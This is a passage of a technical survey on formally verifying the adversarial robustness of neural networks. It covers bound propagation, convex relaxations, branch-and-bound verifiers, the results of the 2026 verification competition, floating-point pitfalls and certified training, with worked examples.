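The original input is (0, 0) and the ball has an ℓ∞ radius of 1, so x1 and x2 each range from −1 to 1. Depending on which units are on, h1 + h2 equals 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 or 2x1. The largest value these can reach is 2, so the margin's true minimum is 1.5 and the network is robust. Checking every case is practical here because there are only four. Both units are unstable, meaning each is on for some inputs in the ball and off for others, and each additional unstable unit can double the number of cases.

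### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each unit. Together the limits of a layer form a box, with a centre μ and a radius r for each unit. An affine layer, which multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds a constant b, turns the box into a new one:

μ′ = Wμ + b, r′ = |W| r

Here |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU layer changes the limits l and u of each unit to max(0, l) and max(0, u).

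In the example, the input box has centre (0, 0) and radii (1, 1). The sums x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both have centre 0 and radius 2, so they range from −2 to 2 before the ReLUs and from 0 to 2 after them. This gives a lower bound on the margin of 3.5 − 2 − 2 = −0.5, and the proof fails because the bound is negative.

The bound is too low because it allows h1 and h2 to equal 2 at the same input, but h1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and h2 only at (1, −1). Intervals give each unit's range but not which combinations of values can occur, and this information is lost again at every layer.

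Gowal and colleagues avoid loosening the bound at the last layer by subtracting the scores before bounding them. Suppose the correct class in the example scores 3.5 + h1 and the wrong class scores 2h1 + h2. Bounding them separately gives at least 3.5 for the correct class and at most 6 for the wrong one, so the lower bound on the margin is −2.5. Subtracting first gives 3.5 − h1 − h2, whose lower bound is again −0.5.

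Computing interval bounds takes about as much computation as two forward passes through the network. The bounds are often very loose for networks trained without them, but training a network with them can make them tighter. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that the best certified training methods still use intervals.

### Linear bounds and CROWN

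A linear bound keeps track of how a unit depends on the input. For an unstable unit h = ReLU(z) whose input z ranges from l to u, three inequalities always hold:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Plotted against z, these bounds enclose a triangle, the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. The triangle is a relaxation, a simpler set that contains every value the unit can produce and some it cannot. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where it is too high by −lu/(u − l). Stable units, which are always on or always off in the ball, need no relaxation because they are linear there.

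CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, keeps the upper line and a single lower line, h ≥ αz. It sets α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which makes the area between the lower line and the ReLU as small as possible. It then works backwards from the margin:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer.
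2. Replace each unit that has a positive weight with its lower line and each unit that has a negative weight with its upper line. The result can only be lower than the margin.
3. Write each z in terms of the units one layer further back, and combine the terms.
4. Repeat until only the input x is left.

The outcome is a linear function a·x + c that lies below the margin everywhere in the ball. Its minimum over a ball around x₀ is

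a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖

where ‖a‖ is the dual norm, ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ ball. This is the formula for a linear classifier again, now applied to a linear function that lies safely below the network's margin.

Both units in the example have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is h ≤ z/2 + 1. Both have negative weights in the margin, and substituting the upper lines gives

margin ≥ 3.5 − ((x1 + x2)/2 + 1) − ((x1 − x2)/2 + 1) = 1.5 − x1 ≥ 0.5

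The proof succeeds because the input x2 raises one unit and lowers the other, so its effects cancel when the two lines are added. Interval bounds don't capture this cancellation because they discard the signs of those effects.

In a deeper network, CROWN needs limits l and u for every hidden unit before it can draw the lines. It finds them with the same backward procedure, one layer after another. For m layers of n units, the computation grows like m²n³, compared with mn² for an interval pass. Zhang, Weng and colleagues still computed bounds for networks of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The method also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh, using tangents and chords as the lines.

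Linear bounds can be looser than interval bounds at some units. If z ranges from −2 to 3, CROWN's lower line is h ≥ z, which allows h to be −2, while an interval gives the correct minimum of 0. The advantage of linear bounds comes from cancellation across units.

These methods can also find a certified radius by raising ε when the proof succeeds and lowering it when the proof fails, until they reach the largest radius they can prove. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 units, CROWN certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.00169 against one randomly chosen wrong class per image. Fast-Lin, an earlier method that requires the lower line to be parallel to the upper one, certified 0.00134. CROWN took 17 seconds per image, and Fast-Lin took 9. If pixel values span a range of 1, CROWN's radius is less than half of one colour level, while the usual attack can change each pixel value by up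 to 8 levels.

### DeepPoly and linear programming

Other researchers derived almost the same bounds from abstract interpretation, a software verification technique that runs a program on whole sets of values instead of single values. In its simplest form, the sets are boxes, which gives interval bounds. DeepPoly, a more precise verifier of this kind, stores two linear and two constant bounds for each neuron, as Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019) explain in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*. Like CROWN, DeepPoly drops one of the triangle's two lower lines and substitutes backwards to the input.

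In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) started from a linear program, which minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Theirs minimises the margin over all activations that satisfy every unit's triangle inequalities. It has a variable for each activation, so solving it for each image and each wrong class would take too long. But every linear program has a dual, a maximisation problem in which any permitted solution gives a valid lower bound on the original minimum. Wong and Kolter showed that a single backward pass through a slightly modified network produces such a solution.

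On the example, all these methods give 0.5, and so does solving the linear program exactly. At the input (1, 0), the triangles allow h1 = h2 = 1.5, which makes the margin 0.5, although the network's actual values there are h1 = h2 = 1.

### The convex relaxation barrier

If the constant in the margin is 2.5 instead of 3.5, the true minimum is 0.5 and the network is still robust. But the linear bound and the exact solution of the linear program both fall to −0.5, so no method that gives each unit its own triangle can prove this network robust.

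Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) named this limit in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* and showed that it applies to many methods. CROWN, DeepPoly, Fast-Lin and Wong and Kolter's bound are all faster but looser ways of solving the same relaxed problem, which replaces each activation function separately with its tightest convex relaxation. Salman and colleagues also proved that the dual of the relaxed problem has the same optimal value, and that even the dual of the unrelaxed problem gives no tighter bound for ReLUs and most other common activation functions.

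The limit would matter little if existing methods were loose mainly because they solved the relaxed problem only roughly. To find out, Salman and colleagues solved it exactly, with separate linear programs for the limits of every hidden neuron. This took over 22 years of processor time, spread over a cluster of 1,000 machines. They report error rates, which correspond to these accuracies for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units:

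| Training and ℓ∞ radius | Accuracy under PGD | Certified by exact solver | Certified by best linear program | Certified by Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 79.63% | 51.33% | 34.30% | 24.15% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 84.14% | 65.63% | 38.41% | 28.66% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound, 0.1 | 86.61% | 85.55% | 82.76% | 81.68% |

For the adversarially trained network, the best linear program certified about 10 percentage points more of the test images than the fast bound, but this was still 46 points below the accuracy under PGD. Most of that gap comes from the relaxation, not from adversarial examples that PGD missed. The exact solver had an hour per image and often ran out of time on the first two networks, but the images that it proved safe and the best linear program could not still made up at least 27% of the test set.

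The gap nearly disappears in the last row. How much the barrier matters therefore depends on the network, and training on a bound can produce a network for which that bound is tight. But a tighter bound is not necessarily a better training target. Melis and colleagues note that training on linear relaxations consistently gives worse results than training on intervals.

Loose bounds also reduce the certified radius. In the example with constant 2.5, let the inputs range from −ρ to ρ. The interval bound is then 2.5 − 4ρ, the linear bound 2.5 − 3ρ and the true minimum 2.5 − 2ρ. Intervals therefore certify radii below 0.625 and linear bounds certify radii below 0.83, while the network is robust up to 1.25. Salman and colleagues compared certified radii with the smallest radius at which PGD succeeded, on ten images from each dataset. For ordinary and adversarially trained MNIST networks, the PGD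 radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius, even with the best linear program. For CIFAR-10 networks, it was 1.5 to 2 times the certified radius.

### Relaxing several units together

The triangles treat x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 as if each could take any value from −2 to 2 regardless of the other. But the two add up to 2x1, so their sum is at most 2. Singh and colleagues use a network with the same first layer to show what a joint relaxation gains from this. In the notation of the example, with z1 and z2 for the inputs of the two ReLUs, they add the inequality

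2h1 + 2h2 − z1 − z2 ≤ 2

which simplifies to h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + x1. It holds in all four cases: 2x1, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 0 are each at most 1 + x1 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The margin with constant 2.5 is then at least 2.5 − (1 + x1) = 1.5 − x1, which is never below 0.5. This is the exact minimum, and the proof succeeds.

The k-ReLU framework forms groups of k units in a layer and computes the smallest convex set that contains all joint values of each group. For an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 units and an input ball of radius 0.015, the box containing all possible outputs had a volume of 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with a separate triangle for each unit, 5.1 × 10⁷ with pairs and 3.0 × 10⁵ with groups of three. If the reduction is spread evenly over the ten class scores, pairs make each side of the box about a fifth as long as separate triangles do.

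Computation time rises steeply with group size, because a group of k units has 2^k combinations of on and off, and combining them into one convex set can itself take time exponential in k. Singh and colleagues computed the sets directly only for pairs and triples, and approximated larger groups by the smaller groups inside them.

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, use joint bounds for only two or three units, all in the layer where single-unit bounds seem to lose the most precision. They tested this in Marabou, a verifier that computes initial bounds and then splits whatever remains unproved into cases. On 272 robustness questions about small MNIST networks with piecewise-linear activations, Marabou settled 174 within the time limit of almost four hours starting from DeepPoly's bounds. It settled 245 with joint bounds for the selected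 units, but only 40 with joint bounds throughout the network, because computing them took too long. Joint bounds throughout worked best on one network that included multiplication and softmax, where Marabou settled all 36 questions with them, 29 with selected joint bounds and 10 with DeepPoly's bounds.

It is also possible to get past the barrier one unit at a time. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, relax each unit as a function of all the values that feed into it, and not only of their weighted sum. For the first unit of the example, their theorem gives two upper bounds:

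h1 ≤ 1 + x1, h1 ≤ 1 + x2

The triangle's upper line is only the average of these two. The second unit satisfies h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding this to h1 ≤ 1 + x2 gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2, so the margin with constant 2.5 is again at least 0.5. The triangle fails here because it reduces two inputs to one number before relaxing, which hides the opposing effects of x2.

A unit with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found an algorithm that finds the most violated one in time proportional to the number of inputs. They also proved that the gap between the triangle relaxation and their tighter one can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. In their experiments, a fast version that substitutes backwards, much as CROWN does, verified more images than solving the triangle linear program exactly. Their relaxation is the tightest possible for one unit whose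 inputs fill a box. In deeper layers, the inputs are hidden units that cannot take every combination of values in their box, so some looseness remains.

### What joint relaxations can and cannot express

Theorists have studied which functions can be computed by a ReLU network that a given relaxation bounds exactly. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation can do this for every convex piecewise-linear function of one variable, while intervals cannot. It also shows that joint relaxations can do it for every piecewise-linear function of one variable with a single layer.

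With two variables, the triangle fails even for the larger of two numbers. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, work through this case for inputs between 0 and 1, writing the maximum as

max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2)

The triangle relaxation bounds the ReLU above by (x1 − x2)/2 + 1/2, which gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the maximum of x1 and x2, although its true largest value is 1. A relaxation that also relates the ReLU to x2 adds the inequality ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, which lowers the bound to exactly 1. Rewriting the network would not make the triangle relaxation exact, because an earlier theorem that Mao and colleagues cite shows that it is inexact for every ReLU network that computes this maximum.

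Joint relaxations have a limit of their own. Mao and colleagues proved that even the tightest possible relaxation of each whole layer fails to give exact bounds for some networks. The reason is that a convex set has to contain every point between any two of its points, while the values a layer can actually produce may leave gaps. In the running example there are no gaps. The possible pairs (h1, h2) fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), so a convex set can match them exactly. Mao and colleagues use the same square of inputs with a different first layer:

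u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5x2 − 0.5), u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.5)

This layer can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the point (1, 1) halfway between them. Suppose the next layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. The true minimum is 1, but any convex relaxation of the first layer includes (1, 1), where the value is 0. Scaling up the output weights can make this error arbitrarily large.

Relaxing several layers together does not remove the problem. If the layers relaxed together make up any fixed fraction of the network less than the whole, the relaxation still fails on some network, because adding layers that only copy their input can separate the parts that would have to be relaxed together. The result also holds for sigmoid and tanh networks, and Mao and colleagues therefore call it a universal convex barrier. They checked all their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

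These are worst cases, and they do not show how much joint relaxations lose on trained networks. Mao and colleagues also proved that for every function a ReLU network can compute, there is a network computing it whose outputs the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. Their construction cannot help verify a given network, because it builds the exact output bounds into the new one, so those bounds must already be known. But the result means that exact certification by convex relaxation need not restrict which functions a network can compute, and Mao and colleagues suggest training networks with joint relaxations for this reason. For an existing network, splitting the ball into parts on which the relaxation is exact can close the remaining gap.

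## Exact verification by splitting into cases

When every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and its smallest margin is easy to compute. Exact verifiers split the ball into cases until each one is linear or a relaxation can decide it. They are complete, meaning that they eventually either prove that the prediction never changes or find an adversarial example, but they can take too long when there are many cases.

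### Why the problem is NP-hard

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that a fast method for every verification question could also solve 3-SAT quickly. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

The proof turns the formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A clause with the three terms q1, q2 and q3 becomes

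y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

This equals 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network's output is the sum of these values, so with n clauses it can reach n only if some assignment satisfies every clause. A verifier that proves the output always stays below n also proves that the formula has no solution.

The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the network needs an extra part that rules out fractions. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that the original version of this part accepted fractions such as 0.5. They replaced it with

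ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. They also proved that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with just one layer and one output.

The difficulty comes entirely from the on/off choices. Given the right pattern of active ReLUs, only a linear program remains, which computers can solve efficiently. A claim that a network is not robust is therefore easy to check if it comes with that pattern. No known method gives a comparably short proof of robustness for every robust network.

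### SMT and mixed-integer encodings

An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. To test robustness, the conditions describe the network, restrict the input to the ball and require some wrong class to score at least as high as the correct one. If the solver proves that no values satisfy them, the network is robust on that ball. The direct way to encode a unit h = ReLU(z) is

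(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z ≤ 0 and h = 0)

With n such units, the solver may have to examine 2^n linear problems.

Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, delays these choices. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, and treats z and h as separate variables that may temporarily violate h = ReLU(z). It repairs violations one at a time and splits a unit into cases only after five repairs. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest, because each split also narrows the range of values other units can take.

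Reluplex was tested on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs, which allow about 2 × 10^90 on/off patterns. Reluplex proved one safety property for 41 of the networks, using about 1.5 million splits and 110 hours of computation, and ran out of time on the other four. The time also depended heavily on the radius. For one input, proving robustness took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and 4 hours at 0.1.

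A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable unit whose input z lies between l and u, it uses a variable a that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

With a = 1, these conditions force h = z, and with a = 0 they force h = 0. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the conditions describe exactly the triangle relaxation. A mixed-integer solver typically starts from this relaxation and then fixes the variables to 0 or 1 case by case. Narrower limits l and u make the triangle smaller, so a good bounding method also speeds up the exact solver.

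General-purpose solvers did poorly on the aircraft networks. The test had eight simple questions, with a limit of four hours each. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs, answered three and timed out whenever it had to split into cases. The best SMT solvers answered two, while Reluplex answered all eight.

### Branch and bound

Most exact verifiers now use branch and bound, which combines case splitting with the fast bounds of the previous section:

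1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If it is positive, the network is robust there.
2. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU and split the ball into the part where it is on and the part where it is off.
3. Compute a new bound for each part. The chosen unit is now linear, so it no longer needs a relaxation.
4. Set aside every part with a positive bound and split the others again.
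5. Stop when no part remains, which proves robustness, or when the search finds an input with a negative margin.

In the two-unit example with margin 2.5 − h1 − h2, the linear bound was −0.5, although the true minimum is 0.5. Suppose the verifier first splits on whether the unit h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) is on or off. If it is off, h1 is 0 and h2 is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5 and this case is verified.

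If the unit is on, h1 equals x1 + x2, but h2 still needs its upper line:

margin ≥ 2.5 − (x1 + x2) − ((x1 − x2)/2 + 1) = 1.5 − 1.5x1 − 0.5x2 ≥ −0.5

This isn't enough, so the verifier splits h2 as well. With both units on, the margin is 2.5 − 2x1, and with only the first on, it is 2.5 − x1 − x2. Both are at least 0.5 for inputs between −1 and 1, which completes the proof.

Three branches were enough, one fewer than the number of on/off patterns. The saving can be much larger in a large network, where a branch settled after 20 splits covers every on/off pattern of the remaining units, possibly thousands of units. The search always ends, because in the worst case it fixes every unit and solves a linear program for each pattern.

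### What α,β-CROWN adds

The verifier α,β-CROWN uses CROWN's linear bounds in branch and bound. Its developers describe its components in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

The α stands for the slopes of the lower lines. For an unstable ReLU, the line h ≥ αz is valid for every α between 0 and 1, but CROWN always uses 0 or 1. Suppose the margin is 0.4 + h − z/2 and z ranges from −1 to 1. Setting α to 0 or 1 gives a lower bound of −0.1, while setting it to ½ cancels the z terms and gives 0.4, the true minimum. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent on the bound. Every slope in the range gives a sound bound, so the search does not have to find the best one.

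The β brings the split conditions into the bound. Suppose a branch has the lower bound 1.5 − x1 − x2 and contains only inputs with x1 + x2 ≤ 0, because one unit is off there. Over the whole square of inputs, the bound falls to −0.5 at (1, 1), a point outside the branch. The verifier can add β(x1 + x2) for any β ≥ 0. This term is never positive inside the branch, so the sum is still a lower bound there. With β = 1, the bound becomes 1.5. Gradient ascent can tune β along with the slopes, so the verifier doesn't need to solve a separate linear program for each branch.

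Cutting planes tighten the relaxation further. They are inequalities that the network always satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. Adding one of them, h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + x1, proved the running example without any splitting. α,β-CROWN derives some cutting planes from the branch-and-bound search.

Computing the bounds is mostly matrix multiplication, which a graphics processor (GPU) can do for many branches at once. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver.

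### Choosing what to split

The order of the splits matters because a poor choice near the top of the search makes the verifier repeat similar work in both halves. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares several splits before choosing one. At the first few levels of the search, it shortlists 10 or 15 unstable ReLUs and simulates two levels of splitting for each.

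In Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, they score a split by how many other units it fixes. If it fixes a units in one half and b in the other, the score is

ab/(a + b + 1)

Fixing nine units in one half and one in the other scores 0.8, whereas fixing five in each scores 2.3. The formula favours balanced splits because the verifier has to finish both halves. The simulation can also show, without extra computation, that another unit never needs a split, because a unit that is on in both halves is on everywhere.

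Lookahead increased the number of questions Marabou solved on one benchmark from 30 to 47 out of 235. With other lookahead settings, Marabou solved as few as 36. One hard question took 66 seconds instead of 538, but an easy one took 2.5 seconds instead of 0.2 because lookahead adds work. The gains in α,β-CROWN were smaller. It solved 619 of 1,072 questions instead of 617, and its average time fell by 4% to 22% depending on the network. Its usual rule already simulates one level of splitting, which probably left less room for improvement.

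A verifier can also split the ranges of the inputs instead of splitting on the ReLUs. This works well when a network has only a few inputs. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, uses this method for smaller problems.

*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) covers attackers who can change only a few pixels, but by any amount. The allowed images form an ℓ0 ball, where distance is the number of changed pixels. The method splits this set into cases by which pixels change. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 × 10^12 possible choices of five pixels, too many to check one by one.

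Suppose a linear bound on the margin starts at 0.8, and an attacker may change two of four pixels, which can lower the bound by 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The worst pair lowers it by 0.9, to below zero, so the proof fails. In the branch where the fourth pixel must be one of the two, the worst loss is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, and the proof succeeds. The verifier then has to split further only where the attacker changes two of the three stronger pixels.

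FocusBranch also reduces the number of branches by grouping choices of pixels. For example, if at least two changed pixels are in the set {1, 3, 7, 8}, there are six possible pairs, but each pair is contained in {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} or {3, 7, 8}, so three branches can cover them instead of six. The program estimates from samples which grouping will be fastest, and passes any case it can't split further to a mixed-integer solver.

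With up to five pixels changed, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the candidate images on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones. The strongest earlier method verified 42.5% and 61.4%. Most of the images came from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, and only ten came from CIFAR-10.

### Results of the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run every verifier on hardware of equal cost. Each question combines a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, and nothing if it runs out of time. An incorrect answer costs 150 points, as much as 15 correct answers earn. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark receives 100. The main track in July 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions:

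| Verifier | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

The runner-up, Vibecheck, was written largely by AI. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines known techniques, including optimised slopes and mixed-integer solving, with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that they describe as "maybe new".

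Progress since Reluplex is clearest on the aircraft networks. The competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 questions about them, and the top three verifiers answered every one. Results on larger networks were more mixed:

| Network | Parameters | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| ResNets for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
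| ResNet for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 for ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends less on its size than on how many units can switch on or off within the allowed inputs and how loose the initial bounds are. VGG-16, the largest network in the table, was not the hardest. Some of its questions allow changes to only one pixel, which may leave few ReLUs unstable. Verifiers could also handle networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. On a benchmark of networks trained for certification, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 questions.

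The transformers were very small, with two or three layers and three attention heads. The perturbation radius was 1/255, an eighth of the usual radius for CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy was only about 60%. Attention also includes multiplication and softmax, so a transformer is still nonlinear after every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive. α,β-CROWN extends its splitting to these operations.

These success rates are not certified accuracies. The transformer and ResNet benchmarks exclude images that CROWN could verify easily, and the transformer benchmark also excludes images for which PGD found an adversarial example. Adversarially trained networks can still be too hard to verify at the usual radius, as Melis and colleagues' seven-layer network was.

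### Errors in verification software

A sound algorithm can still give a wrong certificate if its implementation has a bug. Ladner and colleagues counted results as incorrect for eight of the 13 verifiers: 955 for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT, 2 for SobolBox and 1 each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. The count includes missing or invalid counterexamples, so many of these results are not false proofs. Agate's developer, for example, traced part of its poor result to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

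False proofs are also harder to detect. When verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. If no verifier finds one, a false proof can earn full points. SobolBox, for example, bases its "safe" answers on sampling and optimisation, and its developer describes them as high-confidence but unsound. It still received credit for 204 of these answers and had only two incorrect results in total.

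The transformer benchmark also contains almost no properties with known counterexamples that could expose a mistake. ACT reported proving all 200 properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and this may be correct. But ACT had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, even though it checks for bugs by running sample inputs and testing whether the network's values stay within the computed bounds.

Two benchmarks address this directly. One builds networks from 3-SAT formulas with known answers, using gadgets inspired by Katz and colleagues' hardness proof. It has 100 questions, half of them built from formulas that have a solution. α,β-CROWN answered all 100 correctly, while SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, got 14 wrong.

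The other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples designed to be hard for attacks such as PGD to find. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, found 45 of them and proved 14 properties, but its one incorrect result kept it out of first place on this benchmark. Vibecheck found 39, also proved 14 properties and made no errors. PyRAT found only 7, and NeuralSAT had 8 incorrect results. A verifier can miss counterexamples without making a soundness error, because it may leave a question open.

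### Rounding errors

Most verifiers prove statements about real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a limited number of digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two programs that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore compute different scores for the same image.

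The verifier's own calculations are also subject to rounding error. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Their program checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They said this increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee soundness.

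Attackers can exploit these errors. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) how to find images that a complete verifier wrongly certifies as robust. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Dániel Zombori and colleagues designed networks in which rounding made the verifier's answer very different from the network's actual robustness. The same technique could add a backdoor to any network without the verifier detecting it. Requiring a margin well above the usual rounding error would help with an ordinary network, but not with one designed to magnify the error.

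Rounding also makes it harder to judge a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted small violations of the limits on the input, so one verifier could prove a property, another could report a counterexample slightly outside the limits, and both could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers recomputed the network's output with one fixed program. A counterexample that met the output condition only to within 0.0001 still earned points but could not overturn another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues note that the fixed program also rounds, so the result in borderline cases still depends on the software.

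A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers say its results account for floating-point error when it runs on a CPU. They do not make the same claim for GPUs, which it uses for larger networks.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could also output its proof for a separate, much simpler program to check. For branch and bound, the proof would list the splits and give a short calculation for each final branch. In the running example, consider the branch where the first unit is off. An adversarial example there would need h2 ≥ 2.5, because h1 is 0 and the margin must not be positive. But the upper line gives

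h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 ≤ (1 + 1)/2 + 1 = 2

No number is both at least 2.5 and at most 2, so this branch contains no adversarial example. The checker only has to confirm such calculations, which it can do in exact arithmetic, and check that the branches cover the whole ball. These checks don't depend on how the verifier chose its splits or slopes, so a bug in the search cannot make the checker accept a false proof. This would be useful for a verifier like Vibecheck, because users would not have to trust its AI-written code.

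Katz and colleagues named checkable proofs as a goal in 2017. Ladner and colleagues cite several later methods for producing them, including one by Isac and colleagues (2022), but the competition does not yet require them and lists doing so as a longer-term aim. One difficulty is the proofs' size, because a complete proof has to cover every branch created by splitting, and Reluplex needed an average of about 37,000 splits for each of the 41 aircraft networks it verified. A proof that assumes exact real-number arithmetic also leaves out rounding errors in the deployed network, so the checker would need to bound them separately.

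## Training networks that can be certified

A network trained only against attacks can withstand them and still be too hard to verify, as Melis and colleagues' seven-layer network was. Much of the difficulty arises because PGD training computes the loss at only one point of the ball. That loss doesn't penalize a hidden unit for being on in one part of the ball and off in another, as long as the scores are right. Each such unit loosens the bounds and can add a split, even if the network is robust. Certified training includes the bounds in the loss so that a verifier can later finish its proof.

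### Unstable units and failed proofs

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, used interval bounds to count unstable ReLUs in CIFAR-10 networks trained in three ways at 2/255. The share of unstable ReLUs was 65.5% after adversarial training, 1.18% after training on interval bounds, and 3.67% after training with their own method, SABR. Interval bounds overcount unstable units, especially in deeper layers, so the true share for the adversarially trained network is probably lower. The overcount still makes certification harder, because a verifier has to treat a unit as unstable until it can prove otherwise. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) found that interval bounds were at least ten times tighter after any of four bound-based training methods than after plain PGD training.

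A network with 1,000 ReLUs of which 100 are unstable has at most 2^100 on/off patterns to rule out, while one with 200 unstable ReLUs can have 2^200. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, therefore added a penalty for each hidden unit with lower limit l and upper limit u:

−tanh(1 + l·u)

The penalty is close to 1 for a unit that ranges from −2 to 2 and close to −1 for one that ranges from 1 to 3, so training prefers units whose limits have the same sign. They kept adversarial training throughout, and added this penalty and three simpler measures one after another to small MNIST networks at a radius of 0.1. One mixed-integer verifier checked them all:

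| Added to adversarial training | Unstable ReLUs per image | Accuracy under PGD | Proved robust | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,518 | 95.04% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| ℓ1 penalty on weights | 505 | 95.25% | 82.17% | 22 s |
| Removal of tiny weights | 503 | 95.38% | 89.13% | 12 s |
| Removal of ReLUs that rarely switch | 278 | 95.12% | 91.58% | 6 s |
| Stability penalty | 101 | 95.13% | 94.33% | 0.5 s |

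The verifier had an hour per image for the first network, which it checked on only 100 images, and two minutes per image for the others. Accuracy under PGD hardly changed, while the share of images proved robust rose from 19% to 94%. The verifier found adversarial examples or errors on only 4 of the first network's 100 images, so most of that network's shortfall came from proofs the verifier didn't finish. The ℓ1 penalty probably helps both by leaving the solver fewer variables and by shrinking |W|, the factor by which interval widths grow at each layer.

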